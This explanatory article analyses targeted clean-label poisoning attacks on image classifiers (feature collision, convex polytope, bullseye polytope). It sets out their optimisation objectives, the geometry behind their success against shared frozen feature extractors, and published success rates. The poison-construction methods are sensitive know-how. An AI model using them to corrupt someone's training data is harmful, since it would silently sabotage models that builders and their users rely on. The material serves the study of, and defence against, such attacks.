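# Why feature-collision poisons work mainly against victims that share a frozen feature extractor

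## What does the attacker control, and which parts of the network does the victim train?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds altered examples to the data on which someone else, the victim, will train a model, so that the trained model makes a mistake the attacker chose. This is a practical threat to image classifiers because their builders often collect pictures from the open web and inspect few of them by hand. Han, Atefi and colleagues recount in *SAGE* (2026) that Nicholas Carlini's group showed an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to.

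Feature collision (published in 2018), convex polytope (2019) and bullseye polytope (2020) are poisoning attacks that aim to change the label of one test image and leave every other prediction alone. This makes them harder to notice than poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy. The attacker never alters the test image. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker perturbs the image that the finished model has to classify, and in a backdoor attack the attacker trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch, and must later add the trigger to the test image. All three targeted attacks compute their poisons from a network's internal representation of the test image, so their success depends heavily on which representation the victim's network ends up with. Han and colleagues still used feature collision and bullseye polytope, among other attacks, to test their 2026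 defence.

### The classifier in two parts

An image classifier of the usual kind has two very unequal parts. The feature extractor, written φ, comprises every layer up to the last hidden one. It turns an image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). The head is the final linear layer. For each class k it holds a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k, and it computes a score

s_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k.

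The head's only input is φ(x), and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Because the scores are linear in φ(x), the boundary between any two classes is flat in feature space, even if it is curved in pixel space.

In ResNet-18, a fairly small network used throughout these experiments, the feature vector has 512 entries. With ten classes, the head has 10 × 512 weights and 10 offsets, or 5,130 parameters, while the extractor has roughly 11 million.

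### One frog and five ships

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses an example that illustrates all the vocabulary. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker wants the victim's network to classify one particular photograph of a frog as a ship.

That frog photograph is the target, a test image that is not in the training data and that nobody alters. The attacker wants the victim's network to classify it as a ship, so ship is the base class. Another wrong label, such as deer, does not count as success. The attacker makes the poisons by slightly changing the pixels of five ordinary ship photographs, the base images. The victim trains on 500 images, fifty per class, and the five poisons are among the fifty ships, so they make up 1% of the set. Zhu and colleagues repeated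 the exercise with fifty different frogs, one at a time.

The poisons are clean-label, meaning that a person who looks at them still sees ships and labels them as ships. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that an attacker who controls the labels can attack much more easily, by putting the target itself into the training set under the wrong label and letting the network overfit. An attacker who leaves pictures on the web for others to collect and annotate controls only the pixels.

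How far may the pixels move? The perturbation budget sets the limit: no pixel value of a poison may differ from the base image by more than some ε. Zhu and colleagues allowed 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 25.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 100 may then end up anywhere between about 75 and 125. Under the stricter budget of 8 out of 255, which later became a standard, the same pixel stays between 92 and 108. (Shafahi and colleagues mostly used no hard limit. Their attack adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the base image.)

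Whether a poison is clean depends on how much the attacker may change the image. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced the two older attacks with their original settings and got some visibly damaged images, including an unrecognisable cat. Han and colleagues, however, cite an inspection in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that perturb features and keep their labels. These findings can both be true. A tight perturbation budget hides the poison better but leaves the attacker less room to move its features, so success under a loose budget is weaker evidence of a truly clean-label threat.

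The limit on pixel changes is separate from the number of poisons, although papers sometimes use the same letter for both. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ε for the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned.

The word "target" is even more confusing, because papers use it differently. Zhu and colleagues call ship the "target class" because the attacker wants the frog classified as a ship. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the same experiment but call ship the base class and frog the target class. In *Poison Frogs!*, the frogs are usually the base images and the target is an aeroplane. In what follows, the target is always the single untouched test image, and the base class is the class of the poisons.

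### What the attacker knows

The attacker chooses the target, the base images and the perturbations, and controls nothing after that. The victim chooses the training procedure, the order of the images and the length of training. How much the attacker knows varies a lot from paper to paper.

The attacker needs their own network to compute features, called a surrogate (Zhu and colleagues say "substitute"). In the white-box setting, the victim's feature extractor has the same weights as the surrogate. Shafahi and colleagues assume this setting and justify this by noting that many people build on the same few published networks. Their attacker knows the model and its parameters but not the victim's training data.

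In the grey-box setting, the victim's extractor has the same architecture as the surrogate but different weights, for instance because it was trained from a different random seed. In the black-box setting, the victim's architecture is also one the attacker did not use. Zhu and colleagues work in these two settings. Their attacker cannot query the victim's model, and instead collects a similar training set and trains up to eighteen surrogates on it, three for each of six architectures, in the hope that poisons that work on all of them will also work on an unseen model. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) uses the same setup in its main experiments. Its attacker knows the data the victim's extractor was originally trained on, but knows only the poisons in the smaller set the victim will train on next.

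### Three ways to train

If the five altered ship images reach the victim's training set, their effect depends on which weights the victim trains and on those weights' starting values.

With frozen-extractor training, the victim takes a pretrained extractor, keeps its weights fixed, and trains only a new head. Without random cropping or similar augmentation, each training image's feature vector never changes, so the victim is fitting a linear classifier to a fixed set of vectors. In the ResNet-18 example, the victim trains 5,130 parameters and leaves the other 11 million fixed. Shafahi and colleagues start the head from random values. This regime is called "transfer learning" or, more precisely, "linear transfer learning", and it is common where people have too few labelled images to train a good extractor of their own.

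End-to-end fine-tuning also starts from a trained network, but the extractor and the head train together, so the feature vector of every picture, including the poisons and the target, can drift. How far it drifts depends on the learning rate and the length of training, and victims in these experiments tend to use low learning rates. Zhu and colleagues used 0.0001 for the whole network, against 0.1 when they trained only the head. Shafahi and colleagues used 0.0000185 for ten passes over the data. They also fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10, the data on which the network had been pre-trained, with the poisons added. Schwarzschild and colleagues observe that this is equivalent to letting the attacker tamper with the dataset only for the last few epochs.

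In training from scratch, the victim sets all weights to random values and trains them all on the poisoned data. In the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, this means 200 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images and an initial learning rate of 0.1. End-to-end fine-tuning trains the same weights and lowers the same kind of loss, but the two settings differ in where the weights start and how far they move. In training from scratch, the poisons are also present from the first step, while the features are still forming.

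When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker also has no weights to copy in advance. Xu and colleagues call their attacks white-box, by which they mean that the attacker knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme. They train their from-scratch victim from eight different random initialisations. An attacker who knows everything on that list still doesn't have the weights that such a victim will end up with.

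### A trap in the name "end-to-end training"

In the 2018 and 2019 attack papers, "end-to-end training" means fine-tuning a pre-trained network end to end, not training one from scratch. Shafahi and colleagues state that their network was "initialized with pretrained weights (warm-start)". Zhu and colleagues use the term for training the extractor and classifier jointly, and their victims also start as networks pre-trained on 48,000 clean images. Aghakhani and colleagues adopted a better name for this, "end-to-end transfer learning".

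According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original experiments on feature collision and convex polytope both included a frozen extractor and end-to-end fine-tuning, but not training from scratch. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) built the *MetaPoison* attack for that harder case, and they likewise wrote that no earlier clean-label attack had been demonstrated against networks trained from scratch. They call the regime "end-to-end training from scratch", where "from scratch" distinguishes it from end-to-end fine-tuning.

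So a success under "end-to-end training" in the two older papers is evidence only about a victim who fine-tunes a pretrained network, not one who trains from random weights.

### Shared and frozen are separate conditions

The usual summary is that these poisons work against a "shared frozen extractor". The phrase packs two conditions together. Shared means that the victim starts from the weights the attacker used to compute the poisons. Frozen means that those weights do not move while the victim trains. Either can hold without the other:

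| | The extractor stays fixed | The extractor trains with the head |
|---|---|---|
| **The victim starts from the attacker's weights** | Shared and frozen: a new head on the attacker's own extractor | Shared but not frozen: end-to-end fine-tuning of the attacker's extractor |
| **The victim starts from other weights** | Frozen but not shared: a new head on some other extractor | Neither: end-to-end fine-tuning of some other network, or training from scratch |

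The attack could fail in different ways depending on which of the two conditions is not met. If the victim has different weights from the attacker, the altered ships may never have been near the frog in the victim's feature space. If the victim starts with the attacker's weights and trains them further, the ships start near the frog, but training may then separate them from it. Training from scratch is the most realistic test for some victims, but it changes both conditions at once, so it can't show which of these failures occurred.

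Comparing the original papers doesn't settle the matter either. Shafahi and colleagues worked in the upper row of the table and Zhu and colleagues in the lower one, so comparing feature collision in the first paper with convex polytope in the second changes both the attack and the victim's weights. The frozen-extractor part of the 2021 benchmark varies only whether the extractor is shared, because it tests the same poisons on the extractor the attacker was given and on two extractors with other architectures, all of them frozen. Comparing victims along the upper row, with the same attack and starting weights, would isolate the effect of freezing the extractor.

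Huang and colleagues name both conditions for feature collision. The attacker must know the extractor, and the extractor "cannot substantially change after the poison is introduced". Both conditions can be partly met. Another extractor may differ from the surrogate in its random seed, architecture or training data, and an extractor that trains may change a little or a lot. The word "substantially" matters because Huang and colleagues also say that the attack works against fine-tuning, which does change the extractor. Xu and colleagues' design reflects a similar expectation, since they run feature collision only against a frozen extractor but run bullseye polytope against both a frozen extractor and training from scratch.

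Which of the two conditions does the attack require, and how does the geometry of the features, or the way training moves them, explain why?

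## Why does a poison that collides with its target fool a newly trained head?

When the victim uses the same extractor as the attacker and keeps it frozen, both conditions hold. A short argument then explains most of the attack, starting from a poison whose feature vector matches the target's.

### How to make the collision

Shafahi and colleagues begin with a base image x_b, here one of the ships, and the target x_t, the frog. The poison x_p is the image x for which this sum is smallest:

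‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + β ‖x − x_b‖²

The feature term, ‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖², is the squared distance between the feature vectors that the extractor gives the candidate image and the frog. The pixel term, ‖x − x_b‖², is the squared distance between the pixel values of the candidate image and those of the ship photograph. It keeps the poison looking like a ship, so that an annotator still labels it "ship". The number β sets the weight of the pixel term. A large β gives a clean-looking ship whose features have barely moved, while a small β gives a closer collision but may visibly distort the image.

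To minimise the sum, the attacker starts from the ship and alternates two steps. A gradient step changes the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the feature distance fastest. A correction then pulls the result, x̂, back towards the ship:

x_new = (x̂ + λβ x_b) / (1 + λβ),

where λ is the step size. If λβ were 0.1, the new image would be about 91% x̂ and 9% ship. Shafahi and colleagues allowed 1,000 rounds in their main frozen-extractor experiment and stopped earlier if the feature distance fell below 3. They took that threshold from the smallest distance between any two training images, so a poison that reaches it is closer to the target, as the extractor measures closeness, than any two training images are to each other.

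The formula does not include the head or any of the victim's other training data. The attacker needs two photographs, and also needs the weights of φ because the gradient runs back through every layer of the extractor.

### Small changes in pixels, large changes in features

A picture can keep the look of a ship and take on the features of a frog partly because it has far more pixel values than features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, while InceptionV3, the extractor in the main experiment below, returns 2,048. This gives the attacker more than seventy adjustable numbers for every feature that has to match.

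Small changes also add up if they are coordinated. Suppose one feature were a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker could shift every pixel by the same small amount, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, so that every shift pushes the feature the same way. Shifts with random signs would mostly cancel. If all the weights had the same size, the coordinated change would move the feature √150,528, or about 388, times as far as typical random noise of equal strength. This figure is only an illustration, because a real extractor isn't a weighted sum and all its features have to reach their target values together. But the attacker can still use the gradient to coordinate the changes. Ordinary pre-training does little to prevent this, since it trains the extractor on natural photographs and rarely, if ever, on pictures altered in this way.

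Researchers had measured the effect before anyone used it for poisoning. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, minimised the same feature distance for more than 20,000 pairs of images, with a hard limit on how much each pixel could change, usually 10 out of 255. The altered picture was often the nearest neighbour, in feature space, of the picture whose features it imitated. In a smaller test with 100 random pairs, the network assigned the altered picture to the other picture's class in 95% of cases and never to its own original class. These pictures were made to fool a network that was already trained, and feature collision adds the step of putting such a picture into somebody's training data.

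### Equal features give equal scores

Suppose that the collision is exact, so that φ(x_p) = φ(x_t). The victim now trains a new head, and the attacker can't predict its weights w_k and offsets b_k. Whatever they turn out to be, for every class k

s_k(x_p) = w_k · φ(x_p) + b_k = w_k · φ(x_t) + b_k = s_k(x_t).

Any head gives both pictures the same score for every class, and therefore the same label. Training pushes the head to label the poison "ship". If the head learns this, it also labels the frog "ship". The frog is not in the training set, so no term in the loss penalises this mistake.

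The equality also holds for nonlinear heads. Any classifier whose only input is φ(x) must give the two pictures the same output, whatever its optimiser, its starting values or the rest of its training data. But the argument requires the extractor to be both shared and frozen.

In practice, collisions are only approximate, and here the linearity of the head matters. Write B for the base class. The lead of B over another class k on some image is the difference between the two scores. Moving from the poison to the target changes this lead by (w_B − w_k) · (φ(x_t) − φ(x_p)), which is at most ‖w_B − w_k‖ times the feature distance. So the target gets the base label whenever

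‖φ(x_t) − φ(x_p)‖ < (s_B(x_p) − s_k(x_p)) / ‖w_B − w_k‖ for every other class k.

The smallest value on the right is the poison's margin, its distance in feature space from the nearest edge of the region that the head assigns to the base class. Zhu and colleagues say that the attack succeeds if the target is closer to the poison than this margin. For example, if the poison leads by 6 points and the weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1.5, the margin is 4, and a target 3 units away gets the base label. A target farther away than the margin may still get that label if it lies in the right direction. The attacker can't check the condition in advance because the victim hasn't yet trained the head that determines the margin.

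### The head has to fit the poison

The argument works only if the trained head gives the poison the label it carries in the training data. That may not happen, because the extractor places the poison among the frogs, and a head trained only on clean data would label it "frog".

With the usual cross-entropy loss, a plain gradient step on a training image x with label y adds η(1 − q) φ(x) to the weight vector w_y, where η is the learning rate and q is the probability that the head currently gives to the correct label. An image that the head already classifies correctly with confidence has q near 1 and hardly changes the weights. The poison starts with q near 0 and changes them a lot, so it can matter even among hundreds or thousands of other images. Since φ(x_p) is almost equal to φ(x_t), every such step raises the frog's ship score nearly as much as the poison's. Koh and Liang (2017), in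 *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, observed a related effect when they attacked a frozen InceptionV3 by altering training images. The most useful images to alter were ambiguous or mislabelled ones, on which the model had a high loss.

Clean frogs close to the target have the opposite effect. As the head shifts to fit the poison, these frogs' q falls, their gradient steps grow, and those steps raise the target's frog score. The outcome then depends on whether a flat boundary can separate the poison from the frogs, which is impossible if the frogs surround it in feature space. Three frogs are enough to surround a point in a plane, but in 2,048 dimensions it takes at least 2,049, so a small training set has too few frogs to surround the poison. Koh and Liang likewise expected such attacks to become harder as the number of training examples grows.

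Even a head that fits the poison can classify the target correctly, because the boundary may run through the small gap between them. Zhu and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional toy example with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin. The two poisons are the closest training points to the target, yet the classifier still labels the target correctly.

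The attack also depends on how the victim trains the head. Zhu and colleagues assume a "rational victim" who overfits because test accuracy often keeps improving after the training loss has levelled off. This assumption fits much practice, but they built it into the experiment by choosing a learning rate that made the head overfit its 500 images. If a victim stops early or penalises large weights heavily, the trained head may still label the poison "frog". An exactly colliding target gets the same scores as the poison, so it is then also labelled "frog" and the attack fails.

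The attacker can improve the odds by adding more poisons or by choosing an unusual target. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes the aim of adding poisons as saturating the region around the target with examples from the base class. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an outlier has few training images around it, so the boundary can move there with little effect on overall accuracy.

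### Dogs and fish

The best-known result for feature collision comes from an experiment in which the head was almost certain to fit the poison. Shafahi and colleagues froze all of InceptionV3 except the last layer and trained a new head from random values to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 900 ImageNet photographs of each, plus a single poison, and they trained for 100 passes over the data. They repeated this with a new head and a new poison for each of 1,099 test photographs (698 dogs and 401 fish), using each photograph as the target once.

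The attack succeeded all 1,099 times. The poisoned heads gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test images, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst, too little for a victim to notice. The result held when a hard limit of 2 out of 255 replaced the pixel penalty.

Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally attainable, and they attribute their result to the head having more weights than there are training images. A two-class head on 2,048 features has 2,048 weights that matter, the differences between the weights of the two classes. Requiring a chosen score for each of the 1,801 training images gives 1,801 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns. Such a system normally has many solutions for any choice of scores, so the head can fit the poison and still classify every clean image correctly. They say this holds as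 long as the data contain no duplicate images, but strictly the feature vectors must be linearly independent, which is a slightly stronger condition. They report a training loss below 0.00001 and no misclassified training images in any run.

Duplicates also affect the attack itself. If the training set contained an exact copy of the target with its true label, the head would need very large weights to give opposite labels to the copy and the poison, whose feature vectors are nearly identical. Shafahi and colleagues removed all test images that also occurred in the training data, to rule out cheating by using one picture as both base and target. This also excluded the targets whose clean copies in the training data would have counteracted the poison most.

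A version with three classes gave the same result. Adding 900 cats brought the clean training set to 2,700 images, and all 100 attacks on randomly chosen targets succeeded. Accuracy on clean test images was 96.4%. With this many images, the head is no longer guaranteed to fit every possible labelling, however many classes it has, because 2,700 vectors with 2,048 entries each can't all be linearly independent. The paper's comparison of 2,700 images with 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights therefore doesn't show that the head can fit everything. The head could still fit this training set because the clean photographs were easy to separate and only one example was out of place.

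Koh and Liang had attacked the same network on the same task a year earlier. Their method estimates how a small change to one training image would alter the trained model's loss on the target, changes the image accordingly, retrains the head and repeats. Altering one training image flipped the prediction on 335 (57%) of the 591 test images that the clean model had classified correctly. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

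The gap between 57% and 100% overstates the advantage of colliding features, because the two attacks worked under different constraints. Koh and Liang altered one of the 1,800 images already in the training set, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. Koh and Liang also allowed only changes that vanish when the pixel values are rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 255. Shafahi and colleagues used a looser limit of 2 out of 255, although they describe it as the one Koh and Liang used. Feature collision clearly takes less knowledge and work, since the attacker needs neither the victim's training data nor repeated retraining.

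These early results, from 2017 and 2018, cover only two or three easily separated classes and one extractor. In the stricter 2021 benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, the same attack on a shared frozen extractor succeeded only 22% of the time on one dataset and 49% on another. The equal-features argument applies to this benchmark as well as to the dog-versus-fish experiment, so the lower rates mean that the collisions were too loose, the heads did not fit the poisons, or both.

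### A wrong label in feature space

A head on a frozen extractor learns from pairs of feature vectors and labels. The poison contributes the pair (φ(x_p), "ship"), and φ(x_p) is nearly the same as φ(x_t), the feature vector of the frog photograph. The head therefore trains on nearly the same pair as it would if the victim had added the frog photograph itself, mislabelled as a ship, although an annotator looking at the poison sees a correctly labelled ship.

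Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, state this view and call their own clean-label method a "dirty-label poisoning attack in the feature space". They want to make it easier to find out whether a particular picture was in the victim's training set, rather than to cause a targeted misclassification. Their basic method is to add wrongly labelled examples of the picture's class, which makes the model overfit on that class. When they can't control the labels, they take a correctly labelled picture from another class and move its features onto those of an image from the class they are attacking. The same construction serves both goals unchanged, which suggests that it works by pairing features with the wrong label.

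On this view, a fixed φ gives the attacker the same power as control over the labels. The poison has the same features for everyone who trains a head on the same extractor, so the attacker can compute the false pair of features and label in advance. The pair stays false throughout training because φ doesn't change, so the victim can lower the loss on it only by changing the head. In practice, this means rotating the decision boundary until the poison lies on the ship side. The extractor could already give a ship a frog's features before the attack. The attacker exploits this weakness, and the harm comes from a head that fits its training pairs correctly.

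Koh and Liang suggest that a defender might detect their altered training images in feature space. In pixels, the images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in features they moved by about as much as that average distance. A search for strange feature vectors may still find little, because Sabour and colleagues found that the features of their altered images looked like those of ordinary photographs. A colliding poison is unusual in its combination of features and label. For example, it may be labelled "ship" while its nearest neighbours in feature space are frogs.

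## What do the convex polytope and bullseye polytope attacks add?

Feature collision requires each poison to reproduce the target's whole feature vector, which is hard when the image is small and the perturbation budget is tight. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values for ResNet-18's 512 features, or six per feature, compared with more than seventy in the dog-and-fish experiment. Extra poisons don't improve this ratio, because each one must match all 512 features.

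Zhu and colleagues saw the effect of these tight constraints when they tried to make altered pictures of hooks collide with a picture of a fish in feature space. The optimisation added the fish's tail to one hook picture and almost a whole fish to another. Their convex polytope attack only requires the poisons to surround the target in feature space, so no single poison has to match it.

### Surrounding the target

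Write t for the target's feature vector φ(x_t) and p_1, …, p_n for the feature vectors of the n poisons. (The papers call this number k, which already stands for a class here.) A convex combination of the poisons is a weighted average

c_1 p_1 + … + c_n p_n, with every c_j ≥ 0 and c_1 + … + c_n = 1.

The set of all these averages is the convex hull. For two points it is the line segment between them, for three it is usually a triangle, and for any finite number of points it is called a polytope.

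The attack looks for poison images and coefficients that make

‖t − Σ c_j p_j‖² / ‖t‖²

as small as possible, with every pixel inside the perturbation budget. The value is zero exactly when the target lies in the hull. If the attacker has several surrogates, the attack adds up this quantity over all of them, and the division by ‖t‖² stops a network with large feature vectors from dominating the sum. Each surrogate gets its own coefficients, so the target may sit near one corner of the polytope in one network and near another corner in the next.

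Zhu and colleagues first hold the images fixed and solve for the best coefficients. They then hold the coefficients fixed, take one gradient step on the pixels, and clip any pixel change that exceeds the budget. They repeat both steps up to 4,000 times.

### Why the hull is the right condition

The convex polytope attack relies on a proof by Zhu and colleagues that the target lies in the poisons' convex hull if and only if every linear head that gives all the poisons the base label also gives it to the target.

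Suppose first that it does lie there, so that t = Σ c_j p_j. The lead of the base class B over another class k at a feature vector z is

L_k(z) = (w_B − w_k) · z + b_B − b_k.

Because the coefficients add up to 1, L_k(t) = Σ c_j L_k(p_j), so the target's lead is a weighted average of the poisons' leads. If the head gives every poison the base label B, all of those leads are positive, and so is their average. This holds for every class k other than B, so the head labels the target B too.

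For the other direction, suppose that t lies outside the hull, and let u be the point of the hull closest to t. Draw a flat boundary halfway between t and u, at right angles to the line that joins them:

h(z) = (u − t) · (z − (u + t)/2).

At the target, h is −‖u − t‖²/2, which is negative. For any point z in the hull, (u − t) · (z − u) is at least 0. If it were negative, a small step from u towards z would stay in the hull and come closer to t, but u is already the closest point in the hull to t. So h is at least ‖u − t‖²/2 everywhere in the hull, including at every poison. A head that gives the ship class the score h, the frog class the score 0, and every other class a very low constant score therefore labels every poison a ship and the target a frog.

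This second half shows only that such a head exists. The victim's training may well produce a different one, so an attack can still succeed when its target lies outside the hull, but the outcome then depends on the clean data and the optimiser.

### Moving the target to the centre

The convex polytope loss reaches zero as soon as the target touches the edge of the hull. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective then moves it any deeper, so it tends to stay near the edge. Their bullseye polytope attack fixes every coefficient at 1/n and minimises

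‖t − p̄‖² / ‖t‖², where p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_n)/n,

again under the pixel budget and averaged over the surrogates. This loss reaches zero only when the target is the mean of the poisons.

The convex polytope attack also begins with equal coefficients, but Aghakhani and colleagues saw them become uneven from the start, because each update shifts weight towards the poisons that are already closer to the target. The gradient that moves p_j is proportional to c_j, so a poison whose coefficient drops to zero stops moving and may stay an almost ordinary ship image.

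Fixing the coefficients also removes the slowest step. With five poisons and eighteen surrogates, 4,000 rounds took 1,002 minutes for convex polytope and 47 for bullseye polytope. Xu and colleagues later left convex polytope out of their study, which needed thousands of attacks, because one attack took more than an hour, compared with 100 seconds for bullseye polytope and 40 for feature collision.

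The target can be an average as well. Aghakhani and colleagues replaced t with the mean feature vector of several photographs of the same car from different angles, then tested the poisoned models on unseen angles. With a frozen extractor, using five photographs instead of one raised success on the unseen angles by over 16 percentage points, to 49.56%, with no extra poisons. Linearity guarantees only that the base class has the highest average score over the photographs used, so the attack can still fail on some views.

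### Collision is stricter than centring

The three attacks' conditions follow from one another in one direction only. For any poisons and any target,

(smallest value of ‖t − Σ c_j p_j‖² over all coefficients) ≤ ‖t − p̄‖² ≤ (1/n) Σ ‖t − p_j‖².

The left-hand inequality holds because equal coefficients are one of the permitted choices. The right-hand one holds because squared distance is convex, so the squared distance to an average is at most the average of the squared distances. If all the poisons collide with the target, the right-hand side is zero, and so are the other two terms. Full collision therefore implies the bullseye condition, which implies that the target lies in the hull. Neither implication works in reverse, since a target can lie in the hull but away from the centre, and it can lie at the centre of poisons that are all far from it.

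Zhu and colleagues describe feature collision as the special case of their objective in which all coefficients equal 1/n. That is a mistake, as Aghakhani and colleagues note in an appendix, because equal coefficients give the bullseye objective, while collision pulls each poison towards the target separately. The gap between the two can be written out exactly:

(1/n) Σ ‖t − p_j‖² = ‖t − p̄‖² + (1/n) Σ ‖p_j − p̄‖².

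The last term is the spread of the poisons around their own mean. Collision penalises this spread and bullseye polytope doesn't.

Dropping the penalty gives the attacker much more freedom. Twenty-five CIFAR-10 poisons have 76,800 pixel values in total. Collision imposes 25 × 512 = 12,800 feature equations, which still leaves six pixel values per equation. The bullseye condition imposes only 512, or 150 pixel values per equation, because one poison can overshoot on a feature where another falls short.

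The freedom costs little in the way the poisons act on the head, at least at first. As before, a gradient step on poison j adds η(1 − q_j) p_j to the ship weights. If the head gives all the poisons about the same ship probability q, the n steps together add

η(1 − q)(p_1 + … + p_n) = n η(1 − q) p̄,

and p̄ is the feature vector of the frog. The head's ship weights move as they would if the victim had added n copies of the frog photograph, all labelled "ship", although no single poison has the frog's features. Later in training the probabilities drift apart and the equivalence becomes looser. Aghakhani and colleagues offer a more general argument, from a theorem about functions of sets, that a trained classifier depends on the poisons only through the mean of some features. They concede that these features need not be φ, so their argument is a motivation and not a proof.

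### Two poisons in a plane

A two-dimensional example shows what each condition adds. If two poisons are at (1, 3) and (3, 1), their hull is the segment between these points.

A target at (2, 2) is the midpoint between the two poisons, with coefficients ½ and ½. A target at (1.2, 2.8) has coefficients 0.9 and 0.1. Every linear head that fits both poisons also gives both targets the base label. Being in the centre therefore adds nothing to the guarantee as long as the features stay exactly where they are.

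The difference appears when the features change a little. Suppose the target shifts by (−0.3, +0.3) relative to the poisons in the victim's feature space. The central target moves to (1.7, 2.3) and stays on the segment, while the other target moves to (0.9, 3.1), just past the end. A head whose lead for the base class is x_1 − 0.95 fits both poisons, with leads of 0.05 and 2.05, but gives the second target a lead of −0.05, so that target escapes. It escapes even though it is only 0.14 from the nearest poison, while the central target, which can't escape, is 0.99 from it.

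A target at (2.6, 2.6) lies off the segment from the start. The head with lead 5 − x_1 − x_2 gives both poisons a lead of 1 and the target a lead of −0.2, so it fits the poisons and still classifies the target correctly. The head with lead x_1 + x_2 − 3 also gives both poisons a lead of 1, but it gives the target 2.2 and mislabels it. Which kind of head the victim learns depends on where the clean frogs and ships are.

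The example makes the attack look more robust than it would be in a real feature space, because the shift happened to run along the segment. A shift of (+0.3, +0.3) would have moved even the central target off it. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while ResNet-18's feature space has 512, so almost any change in the features moves the target out of the hull, which drawings of a target deep inside a polygon don't show.

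What usually matters, therefore, is how far outside the hull the target ends up. Let r be the distance between the target and some convex combination of the poisons. The target still gets the base label if, for every other class k,

r < Σ c_j L_k(p_j) / ‖w_B − w_k‖.

For the head 5 − x_1 − x_2, the right-hand side is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the target at (2.6, 2.6) is 0.85 away from the segment, so its capture is not guaranteed. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of tolerance to argue for surrounding the target. If any miss smaller than ρ is harmless, feature collision succeeds when the target is within ρ of the nearest poison, while the polytope attack succeeds when it is within ρ of any point of the hull, which is a larger region. With ρ = 0.5 in the example, the region around the segment has an area of 3.6, against 1.6 for the two discs around the poisons. This advantage depends on the poisons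 staying apart, because when they all collide, the hull shrinks to a point and the two regions are the same.

### Does centring cause the improvement?

The bullseye attack puts the target in the centre of the polytope and uses fixed coefficients instead of searching for them. Fixing the coefficients might help by itself because it simplifies the optimisation. To separate the two effects, Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed coefficients, all positive but unequal.

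They ranked the sets of coefficients by entropy, −Σ c_j log₂ c_j, which measures how evenly the weight is distributed. Coefficients of ½ and ½ have an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.9 and 0.1 have 0.47. For five poisons, only equal coefficients reach the maximum of log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Success generally rose with entropy, most clearly against architectures the attacker had not used. The evenness of the coefficients therefore matters, and fixing them does not explain the gain by itself. The coefficients that the convex polytope attack found settled at an average of about 1.70 bits, roughly what equal weights on only three of the five poisons would give.

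The experiment supports centring, but it doesn't show that centring works only because it keeps the target away from the edge. Equal weights also help when the head fails to fit a poison. Suppose the head gives one of the two poisons in the plane a lead of 3 and the other a lead of −1. The target at (2, 2) has a lead of 1 whichever poison the head failed to fit, so it still gets the base label. The target at (1.2, 2.8) depends almost entirely on the poison next to it. If the head failed to fit that one, the target's lead is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6, and the attack fails.

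Aghakhani and colleagues tested a defence that deletes a training image if its nearest neighbour in the victim's feature space has a different label. On average, it deleted 4.28 of the five convex polytope poisons but only 3.18 of the five bullseye poisons, so more of the bullseye poisons had another ship, clean or poisoned, as their nearest neighbour. This is consistent with the bullseye poisons keeping more of their ship features, with only their average lying close to the frog.

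### More poisons, and how many of them the head fits

The proposition assumes that the head labels every poison as intended. Aghakhani and colleagues checked how often this happens, in the frog-and-ship experiment with frozen extractors and 500 training images. They stopped the attack after 800 rounds and averaged over eight victims, none of which had the surrogates' weights:

| Poisons | Share of poisons that the victim labels "ship" | Attack success |
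|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.33% | 28.00% |
| 5 | 84.45% | 42.50% |
| 7 | 86.57% | 49.50% |
| 10 | 88.98% | 57.75% |

With 25 poisons, success reached 75%. Accuracy on clean test images hardly changed, going from 91.92% with three poisons to 91.60% with ten.

Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the improvement from adding poisons to the training of the head. They ruled out easier centring of the target, because the loss generally didn't fall as they added poisons. Most failures occurred because the victim's training set contained clean frogs so close to the target that the head labelled it correctly. In most of these cases, the head also labelled a few of the poisons "frog". Additional poisons make it more likely that the ships near the target outnumber the frogs. The table is consistent with this account, since the head fits about 2.5 of three poisons and about 8.9 of ten.

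The attack needs poisons that surround the target in feature space and a head that fits them, and a larger perturbation budget helps only with the first. With five poisons and a budget of only 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, the victims labelled 96.05% of the poisons "ship", the highest share in any of these tests, yet the attack succeeded only 4.50% of the time. The images had changed so little that they were still ordinary ships, and a head can fit those without also labelling the frog "ship". Success rose to 33.00% at a budget of 0.03, which is close to the standard 8 out of 255, and to 42.50% at 0.1, then barely changed, reaching 43.25% at 0.3.

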